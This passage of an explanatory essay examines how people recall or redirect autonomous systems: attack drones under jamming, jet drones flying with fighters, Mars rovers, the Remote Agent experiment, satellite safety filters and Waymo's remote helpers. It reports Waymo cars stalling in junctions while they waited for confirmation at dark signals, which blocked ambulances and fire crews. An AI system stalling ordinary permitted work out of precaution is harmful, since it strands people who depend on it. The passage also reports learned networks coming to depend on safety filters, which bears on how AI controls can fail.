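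A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres (π × 10² = 314). Other vehicles will be in that circle too. A drone that searches it for "the same" tanks is in practice selecting targets by type, and the directive specifies that a general class of target is not a specific group. A stricter limit would let the drone attack only if the formation is still together within a kilometre or two of where it was, and otherwise make it return, although some attacks would fail as a result.

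### Letting the drone finish the attack

Both sides in Ukraine jam so heavily that drone makers have looked for a way to fly only the last part of the flight without a radio link. Radio tends to fail there because a small attack drone loses its line of sight as it descends behind trees and buildings, and because jammers are located near the most valuable targets.

The usual method, which engineers call terminal guidance, goes like this:

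1. The pilot flies towards the target using live video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. A computer on the drone follows the marked object in the camera image and steers towards it.
4. The drone continues to impact, whether or not the video is still arriving.

A person has picked the target, so the Pentagon would class this as semi-autonomous. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation of this kind raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate comes from a war in which drones and jammers change every few months, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but even half the improvement would explain why armies want the technology.

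A pilot can no longer recall a drone once the radio cannot deliver the order or the drone cannot turn away in time, whichever comes first. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and its pilot marks a target 500 metres away, it will reach the target in 20 seconds. If the drone needs two seconds to swerve and the link holds, the pilot has 18 seconds to call off the attack. If the link fails just after the pilot marks the target, the pilot has no time to call it off.

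Better cameras and computers let pilots mark targets from farther away, which lengthens the time a drone flies without control. If the pilot marks a target from two kilometres, the drone may fly for 80 seconds during which it can't be recalled. In that time, a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 800 metres, and a family could walk out of a house to a targeted truck parked in front of it. Pilots reduce the risk by marking late, but jamming pushes them to mark early.

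These weapons differ in how much they do after losing the signal. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target the operator had already selected, but operators largely flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their path after losing the radio signal and use their own cameras to pick out and rank targets, so they did part of the target selection themselves.

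Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U in 2025 as a drone that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator, even under jamming. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, could already detect and destroy an enemy radar unaided. But a radar can be detected by its transmissions, and few civilian objects emit similar signals. It is much harder to tell an army lorry from a farmer's with a camera.

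It can be hard to establish after an attack whether a drone chose the target itself or lost its link and finished its pilot's attack, because the two look the same from the ground. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a person carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

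### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force hopes to keep the operator close enough to the drone to maintain the link. Its collaborative combat aircraft are jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, carry sensors or weapons, and take orders from a pilot in the air or an operator on the ground.

A fighter pilot has no attention to spare for flying a second aircraft, so the pilot sends the drone a task, such as patrolling an area or turning towards a contact, through a tablet or cockpit display. Mission software on the drone determines how to carry it out, and separate flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. To redirect the drone, the pilot sends a different task, which replaces the old one.

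The first two designs flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A at the end of October. Anduril said nobody steered its aircraft with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight. It flew a planned route by itself while an operator watched.

In a separate test in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger over a military range in Nevada. The Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, was standing in for the new ones. In February 2026, an operator at a ground console sent a series of commands to a YFQ-42A running mission software from Collins Aerospace, and the aircraft carried them out for more than four hours.

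These flights showed that a person can send a task to a jet drone in flight and the drone will change what it is doing. The companies that built the equipment reported the results, and their accounts describe no jamming and no enemy, so the flights are poor evidence of whether an order would reach a drone in a war.

The Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the US Air Force's professional association, argued in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022) that crews must have assured control over these aircraft in highly dynamic operations. Pilots have good reason to insist on this, because a misbehaving drone a few kilometres off the wing can get them killed, while an operator in a van would lose only the drone. The drone may turn into the pilot's path, fire at a friendly aircraft, or reveal the formation's position by switching on its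 radar.

Air combat also leaves little time to correct a drone. Two groups of aircraft that approach head-on at 300 metres per second each close the gap at 600 metres per second, so if they first detect each other at 60 kilometres, they have 100 seconds before they meet. The 28 seconds that an attentive operator needed to redirect the survey drone would use up nearly 17 kilometres of that distance. A pilot who isn't confident that the drone will obey may leave it behind, or keep checking on it when they should be watching the enemy.

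A link of 10 or 20 kilometres between two aircraft in sight of each other is harder to jam than one that runs through a satellite, and a narrow beam makes jamming harder still. But any transmission can reveal where the fighter is, and a stealthy aircraft loses much of its advantage if it has to keep transmitting to its escorts. Control therefore cannot literally be "assured". A realistic version of assured control might combine a link that usually works with behaviour the crew can predict when it doesn't. For instance, a drone that loses contact might hold its fire, keep a set distance and fly to an agreed meeting point.

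Holding fire can also endanger the crew if the drone's missiles were protecting them. Commanders could allow the drone to defend the formation only against incoming missiles. The directive has a similar exemption for supervised weapons that protect vehicles against objects rather than people, but nobody could supervise the drone without a link.

Makers can also require more human involvement in the decision to attack than the technology needs. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate as a group, but an operator must still decide whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A drone under that rule needs a communications link at the moment of attack, so jamming would prevent it from attacking.

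### Should anyone use a weapon that cannot be recalled?

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty to make such rules binding. A strict requirement for timely deactivation would rule out many weapons that may lose contact.

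The campaigners' case rests on what can change after launch. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Someone who sends a weapon beyond recall makes that duty impossible to perform. Soldiers may surrender, an ambulance may stop beside the target, or the intelligence may turn out to be wrong. The commander might learn this half an hour before the strike and be unable to stop it. The campaigners argue that limits set beforehand don't solve this because they cover only the changes somebody anticipated.

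Autonomy also multiplies mistakes, because many drones can share the same software. If a fault in that software misidentifies a vehicle, 500 drones can make the same error before anyone can contact them, whereas a gunner who misidentifies a vehicle makes the error only once.

Defenders of limits set beforehand answer that armies have always used weapons they could not call back, such as bullets and shells. The law has never required that weapons be recallable; it requires reasonable care at the time of the decision. In their view, if a commander knows what the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and has good grounds to expect that no civilians will be there, the commander has exercised control.

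They can add that a rule demanding constant contact would let the enemy stop the weapon by placing jammers near its targets. Armies would then turn to weapons with no link at all, such as artillery, which may do more harm to bystanders than a drone that steers to one vehicle. An enemy who breaks into a recall channel could also turn the weapon around. Finally, they can point to competition between states. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some senior American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to build lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do.

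The comparison with a shell is sound up to a point, but it breaks down as the weapon gets more time to act and more freedom to choose. The examples in this section can be compared on both.

| Weapon | What a person has chosen | Time beyond recall |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | A place | About a minute |
| Drone with a marked target and no link | One object | 20 seconds if marked from 500 metres |
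| Tomahawk Block IV that loses its link at launch | A place | Up to 110 minutes |
| Drone that searches for targets with no link | A type of target and an area | Until it attacks or runs out of power |

A drone sent at a target that a person has marked is beyond recall for less time than a shell, so it is hard to object to the drone while accepting the shell. The Tomahawk is beyond recall for by far the longest time, and commanders can defend its use only when the target is something like a bunker, whose purpose will not change in two hours. A drone that searches for its own target combines both problems, because no person has chosen what it strikes or when.

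The disagreement is therefore largely about how long the facts behind a decision to attack stay true. They may stay true for an hour if the target is a warship in open sea, which is easy to recognise and has few civilians nearby, but they may change within a minute in a town. Limits agreed in advance can provide enough control at sea, provided the weapon reliably keeps to them. They are a poor substitute for control in a town, where new information is likely to arrive and an attacker should be able to act on it.

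The campaigners still have a strong practical point. Commanders under pressure will judge for themselves how stable the facts are, and they can widen a limit from "warships in this strait" to "vehicles on this road" without changing the hardware.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They took up the subject in 2013 and later set up a group of government experts on it. The United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026.

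The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Shortly before it opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During the conference, the ICRC issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count of supporting governments in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

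That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and a few states can block a decision. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that on 20 November the conference decided the experts would go on drafting rules until 2028. The conference did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and left it to the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

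No treaty yet specifically requires that an operator be able to recall an autonomous weapon, and each country sets its own policy within the general laws of war. Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but the resulting treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

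## Spacecraft and rovers: orders that arrive minutes late

Jamming can prevent operators from recalling an armed drone, and distance alone can prevent them from recalling a Mars rover in time. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Even over a perfect link, the operator's information is minutes old, and the rover carries on for minutes more before a new order arrives.

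Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Mars rovers. A signal travelling at 300,000 kilometres per second covers that distance in about 12.5 minutes.

Suppose a rover is driving at 2 metres a minute when its camera shows soft sand 30 metres ahead. By the time the picture reaches Earth, the rover has driven 25 metres. If the operator immediately orders a stop, the rover will have driven 50 metres by the time the order arrives, and will have been in the sand for ten minutes.

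| Distance to Mars | Signal, one way | Earliest a stop order can take effect | Earliest the operator can know it worked | Distance driven before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 3 min | 6 min | 9 min | 12 m |
| Average | 12.5 min | 25 min | 37.5 min | 50 m |
| Farthest | 22 min | 44 min | 66 min | 88 m |

These figures assume an operator who notices and decides instantly. The delay lengthens three of the seven steps in a redirection (noticing, delivering and confirming), and better controls cannot shorten it. Operators can prevent only the problems they foresee at least one round trip ahead, and onboard software has to handle the rest. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes. The craft has to carry out those operations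 by itself.

Contact windows often add more delay than distance does. Rovers send much of their data through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which pass overhead only at certain times. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) note that rover teams must review this data in time to finish the next plan before the day's last chance to send it. Suppose a rover receives orders at nine in the morning and reports at five in the afternoon. If a wheel jams at ten, the operators learn of it that evening, and their new orders arrive the next morning. That is about 23 hours after the jam, and the signal's travel time accounts for less than half an hour of it.

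A rover can usually wait safely for orders because it can stop where it is. Castano and colleagues point out that a probe flying past a moon, which can't stop, may be lost if nothing responds to a fault in time.

### From single moves to goals

The simplest way to cope with delay is to move and wait. The operator orders one short move, looks at the result, then orders the next. This is bearable on the Moon, where a signal's round trip takes under three seconds. At the average distance of Mars, each move takes 30 minutes, including five minutes of thought. Eight hours of unbroken contact, which rovers don't have, would allow 16 moves, or 80 metres at five metres each.

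Rover teams therefore send a day's work at once and redirect a rover mainly by changing the next day's plan. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who plan operations for the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. The planners' teams set milestones two to three months ahead, outline the next three to five Martian days, and write an exact plan only for the next day. Scientists propose observations, engineers run simulations to see how many will fit, and the two groups negotiate a plan, which the engineers then translate into commands.

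A sequence of timed commands works only if the planners predict conditions correctly. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, give the example of a command to fire a thruster at an exact moment and another to shut it off 2.3 seconds later. If the craft has drifted, or already faces the right way, the burn will point it in the wrong direction. A craft that detects such a mismatch normally abandons the sequence and does almost nothing until new orders arrive from Earth.

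Timed sequences also waste time when everything goes well. If each of six activities usually takes 40 minutes but may take an hour, a cautious planner reserves six hours. On a typical day the rover finishes in four hours and sits idle for two.

The third answer is to send goals. In Freed and colleagues' example, the operator orders the craft to keep the right orientation while a camera photographs a target, and the software works out which thrusters to fire, if any. Goals are also less likely than steps to be out of date when they arrive. An order to photograph a rock is probably still sensible 25 minutes later, but an order to turn left 12 degrees may not be.

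In exchange, operators give up some predictability and have to state what they want more fully than they are used to. Chan and colleagues found that planners work out their intentions over many rounds of discussion, and that it was hard to get them to spell these out. For example, a scientist may know that a blurred photograph would do if time ran short, but the software can't take that into account unless someone has written it down.

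Operators can add limits to the goals, as the commander of DARPA's drones did. A rover might pick its own path as long as it avoids slopes steeper than 20 degrees and keeps at least 40% of its battery charge. These limits reduce the damage a badly worded goal can cause.

### The Remote Agent Experiment

NASA tried goal-based commanding on Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. In May 1999 the operators handed control to a program called Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives an example of an order it could accept: "take pictures of the following asteroids and thrust 90% of the time".

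Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks into commands and checked that they took effect. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify faults and suggest repairs. Together they controlled the ion engine, camera, navigation, pointing and some power switches. Operators could still send individual commands through the executive, and a single command from Earth or from the spacecraft's own fault protection would disable Remote Agent completely.

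The run began on Monday 17 May. The planner needed much more trial and error to produce its first plan than it had in a ground test the day before, which worried the team. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on Earth, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. The operators then simulated a camera that would not switch off. Remote Agent retried the switch and, when that failed, made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using. It photographed its asteroids and started the engine.

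At about seven on Tuesday morning, the operators realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down on schedule. The spacecraft's status reports showed that the program was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan, which ruled out both a deliberate abort and a single missed command. Rayman (1999) explained the next day in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the spacecraft was in no danger, so the operators sent several commands to gather information before sending any that might disturb the evidence. They ended the run on Tuesday afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine down.

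The probe was then 122 million kilometres away, and a round trip took just over 13.5 minutes. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the first run lasted 29 hours from 11 a.m. on Monday, so it ended about nine hours after the operators noticed the stall, enough time for 40 round trips. Diagnosis delayed this redirection far more than distance did. The operators could take that long only because the probe was cruising through empty space, and they would not have had the time during the asteroid flyby due in July.

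A timing error left two parts of the executive waiting for each other, so neither could continue. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this. A fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each run has a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs (0.999^3000), and timing on the spacecraft may have made the fault more likely than on the ground.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers refused to send it because there was too little time to test it. They did accept a new six-hour set of goals, which the team wrote and tested overnight, along with a procedure to follow if the program stalled again. Remote Agent ran on Friday with the fault still in place. A lost message left it with a wrong record of the engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless, and the program met the remaining test objectives. One of its developers said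 that without onboard planning, the ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan.

The managers' choice shows a practical advantage of goals. A code change can affect anything the program does, while a new goal mostly runs code that engineers have already tested.

### Why managers restricted such software

The managers of two spacecraft let autonomous software take control when they had least to lose. Remote Agent was originally meant to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission. In 1997 NASA cut it back to an experiment of at most six days during a quiet stretch of the flight, and schedule pressure later reduced the main run to two days. Managers were even more cautious with the Earth Observing-1 satellite. Freed and colleagues report that an experiment with similar software went ahead only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

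They had good reasons. An airline can flight-test new automation with pilots aboard to take over, but a deep-space probe has no pilots. The software also makes too many different decisions to test them all. Remote Agent might have needed a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day run. The team identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them, which exposed two more bugs. They estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes of the two days, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

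Freed and colleagues suggest that a long record of use may be the best source of trust in complex software. Restrictions on its use make that record slow to build, and Remote Agent's two runs totalled just 35 hours. Good performance in a quiet period is also only weak evidence of how the software will perform in a critical one.

Better checking is another option. Before the flight, researchers used model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events in a model of a program, on a different part of the executive and found several timing errors that ordinary tests had missed. A later study concluded that more automated tools would very likely have caught the error that caused the stall too. The restrictions were reasonable given how engineers tested the software at the time, but the stall was avoidable even with planning on board.

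### Operators and a simulated mission to Neptune

A signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so a craft flying past Neptune's moon Triton would have to make nearly all its decisions alone. Castano and colleagues at JPL used an imaginary mission there to study what operators would need. They recruited six people, two from their own team (a scientist and an autonomy engineer) and four from JPL's flight projects (a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data engineer).

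Over three days the group set goals, reviewed simulations, sent the plan and then worked out what the craft had done. They began with a newly discovered plume, a jet of material rising from Triton, that might have vanished before the craft returned. They told the craft to photograph the plume only if its software found it still there. The software found the plume, and the craft photographed it. The researchers then made the simulated camera reset. The craft captured only the lower-priority target of those already in the plan.

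A correct planner could produce this list of photographs if the more important target passed out of view while the camera restarted. But operators who saw only the list might have suspected that the software had ignored their ranking. To tell which had happened, they would need to know when the camera reset, what was still in view afterwards and which options the planner considered. A craft with a slow link may not be able to send all of that.

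The participants asked to see detailed predictions sooner. The tools gave them a rough forecast first and the results of 10,000 simulated runs only later. Those runs showed a 2% chance of photographing all three targets, and one scientist said a team could spend a month arguing about which target to drop before learning that. Participants also liked to switch between a summary of the possible outcomes and individual plans, to see where a plan came close to a power or time limit. A spacecraft engineer thought a team could compare the craft's reports with groups of predicted outcomes to work out which plan it had probably chosen, without waiting for the full records.

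The forecasts led the group to rank all the observations and debate each one's chances of being carried out, instead of deciding which to include. When a new observation cut the chance of an older one from almost 100% to 70%, the scientist who wanted the older one felt that the plan had compromised it, even though it would still probably happen.

The study had only six participants, two of whom already knew the scenario. A facilitator clicked through mock-ups of the tools for them, and no group did the same job with conventional tools. The researchers added the camera reset to see whether operators would trust the craft, but they report themes from the discussions and no measurement of trust. The exercise also ended once the group had analysed the data, so nobody had to send a correction. The study is good evidence of what information operators miss, but it can't show whether that information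 would help them redirect a spacecraft faster or more safely.

### Choosing limits in STARS

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface built largely around limits. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's programme, known as STARS, concerns satellites that inspect other satellites. A neural network chooses each thrust or turn. A separate safety filter checks the choice against limits such as those on speed, temperature, fuel and distance from the other satellite, and changes any action that would break a limit.

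Each limit appears on the operator's screen as a tile. The operator can drag the tiles to rank the limits, switch each limit on or off, and set its value, such as the minimum battery charge. The interface also shows several proposed courses, each from a different algorithm, with the path the satellite would probably take. The operator picks one or substitutes their own. A timeline is meant to show when the safety filter stepped in and why. If the satellite still performs badly, the operator can override it with scripted commands.

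The ranking matters when limits conflict. For example, a satellite low on power may need to turn its solar panels towards the Sun, but the turn would also point a delicate sensor at the Sun. An operator who ranked the sensor first has accepted a lower battery charge to protect it.

The team had hoped to let operators change the balance between mission goals during flight, but the method was not mature enough. Operators can choose a network with a particular priority, such as saving fuel or acting more aggressively, but after that they can do little to direct it except through the limits.

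Switching off a limit may be riskier than it looks. In the programme's training experiments, networks that learned with the safety filter running came to depend on it in dangerous situations, unless the training penalised them each time the filter intervened. Such a network might behave well for months and then fail when an operator removes the limit it relied on. Designers should test each network with each limit switched off before letting operators switch that limit off.

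STARS is designed for satellites around Earth, where signals arrive quickly, but limits such as "stay 100 metres away" also suit long delays because they will probably still be right an hour later. Overrides suit long delays less well. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that a company had let people abort its craft's operations to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong time could raise the risk. With a long delay, an abort sent during a safe pause may arrive in the middle of a manoeuvre, so the craft should be able to postpone it until it can carry it out safely.

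The published STARS screens are mock-ups, and Hobbs and colleagues left operator studies to future work. Nobody has yet shown that people can rank a dozen limits sensibly under pressure.

### Mars rovers in 2026

For more than two years after landing in February 2021, Perseverance carried out its activities at times that people on Earth had set in advance. On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover has been idle much less since then. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. On Board Planner also has three years of regular use on a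 major mission, a track record that Remote Agent never had.

Perseverance also covers nearly all its distance without direct human control, as Loupia (2026) reported in August in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*. In October NASA (2026) announced that the rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. People still decide where it should go, and human planners normally mark the route with waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

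AI has also begun to take over some of that work. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints from the same images and data that human planners use. The drives covered 210 and 246 metres, according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. Engineers made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulation of the rover before sending the commands.

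The AI planned the route on Earth before the drive, and the rover's own software still made decisions along the way. Afterwards, the human planners could replay the second drive in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* to see why the rover had picked one path over others. Two drives, both checked by engineers, are too few to show how often such a planner makes a dangerous mistake. By August 2026, NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing routes.

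Faster planning lets a team base its orders on more recent information, though it doesn't shorten the signal delay. A team that needs four hours to plan and check a drive can't use pictures that arrive in the last four hours before the day's final transmission. Cutting that time to two hours means the team can use a picture that arrives three hours before the transmission to change where the rover goes the next morning.

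## Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

A message between a driverless taxi and a person in an office takes a fraction of a second, compared with many minutes for a Mars rover, but there are far more taxis than rovers. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 people on duty worldwide to help them, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for help at once that the people on duty could not keep up.

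### Advice and remote driving

Waymo calls its system remote assistance. The car does all the driving and contacts a helper when it meets something ambiguous. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern, and asks which lane they close. The exchange goes like this:

1. The car sends its question and goes on making its own decisions while it waits.
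2. Software passes the question to a free helper with training in that kind of request.
3. The helper watches live video from the car, rewinds it if necessary, and answers. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The helper takes the next question, usually from a different car.

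Other companies work in much the same way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US senator Edward Markey that its staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said helpers' answers arrive in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that cars resolve the vast majority of questions before a helper responds. Waymo also said a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed.

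Waymo's remote helpers do not watch the cars between requests for help, so the car itself has to notice when it needs help, which is the first of the seven steps in a redirection. If the car has high confidence in a wrong assessment, it may never request help.

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish this from remote assistance. A remote assistant may give a car advice or new goals, but only a remote driver may perform part of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's helpers are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Choosing a path round a parked lorry is indeed a driver's decision, but the legal distinction still matters because remote driving and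 remote assistance need very different communication links.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sends | An answer or a proposed path | A continuous stream of steering and speed commands |
| Who avoids collisions | The car | The person, at least in part |
| Effect of a half-second delay | Adds little to an answer that takes several seconds | The car travels nearly 7 metres at 30 mph before it responds |
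| If the link fails | The car looks for a place to pull over | The car must take over at once or stop |

The half-second comes from Waymo's figures. A message takes a median of 250 milliseconds each way between a car and its helpers abroad, and 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States. A remote driver abroad would see a hazard 250 milliseconds late, and the order to brake would take another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. At 13.4 m/s, the car would travel 6.7 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no comparable figure for remote assistance.

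Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

### The San Francisco power cut

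On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes they also sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests faster than helpers could answer them, and many cars waited in the road for a reply.

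KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars were stuck for two minutes or more during San Francisco's December power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages. Two minutes is a minimum, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, notes that Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

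In January, Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The transport authority later listed at least three. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

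City staff struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the mayor got through almost immediately by calling senior executives, but ambulance crews don't have those executives' numbers.

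Waymo eventually suspended its service and ordered the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. The company knows of two more that first responders had to move. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said city crews had moved many cars and had become "default roadside assistance".

Waymo has since updated its software to alert cars when they are in an area without power, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also says it has revised its emergency procedures, trained its hotline staff further, introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems, and improved staffing for large incidents. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives could not say how many people it had added.

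The power cut is good evidence that redirection can fail because too few people are available, even when the links work. In its account, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests and did not mention losing contact with the cars. The order to pull over also had to travel over the same kind of link. The dispatcher's phone call connected, but the dispatcher then waited 53 minutes to reach a person. Waymo has not published records that would show whether poor mobile coverage also slowed some of the answers.

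### More questions than people

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes a helper 30 seconds. That makes 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 helpers busy (90,000 ÷ 3,600). If the cars send questions ten times as often, the company needs 250 helpers.

With 70 helpers on duty, the company has more than enough for an ordinary day. In the emergency, 500 questions arrive each minute and the helpers can answer 140. After one minute, 360 cars are waiting, and the last will wait about two and a half minutes more (360 ÷ 140). The queue keeps growing until so many cars have stopped that few are left to send new questions.

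These request rates are invented, and in December only cars in the affected part of one city encountered traffic signals that had lost power. Waymo's actual ratio in February 2026 was about 43 cars to each helper on duty. As with fan-out, that ratio is safe only if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut causes every car in a district to send the same request at once.

The company in the example could clear its queue in several ways:

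| Remedy | What it would take |
|---|---|
| More people | 250 helpers instead of 70 |
| Faster answers | 8.4 seconds each instead of 30 |
| Fewer questions | No more than 2.8 per car per hour instead of 10 |
| One answer for many cars | A single order covering every dark signal in the district |

Keeping another 180 people ready for a rare event would be expensive, and rushing answers would cause mistakes. Waymo's software update mainly reduces the number of requests to helpers, which is sensible for power cuts. It will help less when an earthquake or flood causes a problem that no engineer expected. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and can bring in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road early limits the queue of requests whatever their cause, provided the company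 acts before the cars are stuck.

Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, since Waymo had designed the cars to request remote help but had not arranged for enough of it. But software also determined where the cars waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams show the need for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. California defines the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it can't continue, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle of a junction might meet that definition while blocking a fire engine. If cars could reach the kerb by themselves while waiting for help, long waits would mostly inconvenience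 their passengers.

Outsiders cannot check how close the companies are to another backlog. Markey's office asked seven of them how often helpers step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo withheld its official ratio of helpers to cars as confidential, although it had published the number of each. About half its helpers work in the Philippines, and it was the only one of the seven to use staff abroad.

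A city supervisor questioned whether San Francisco should depend on people so far away in an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that location had played no part in the December failure and that the company could increase staffing with demand. The first claim is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second is negligible when a car waits two minutes. The backlog casts doubt on the second claim, at least for a sudden surge in demand. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

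### When the helper is wrong

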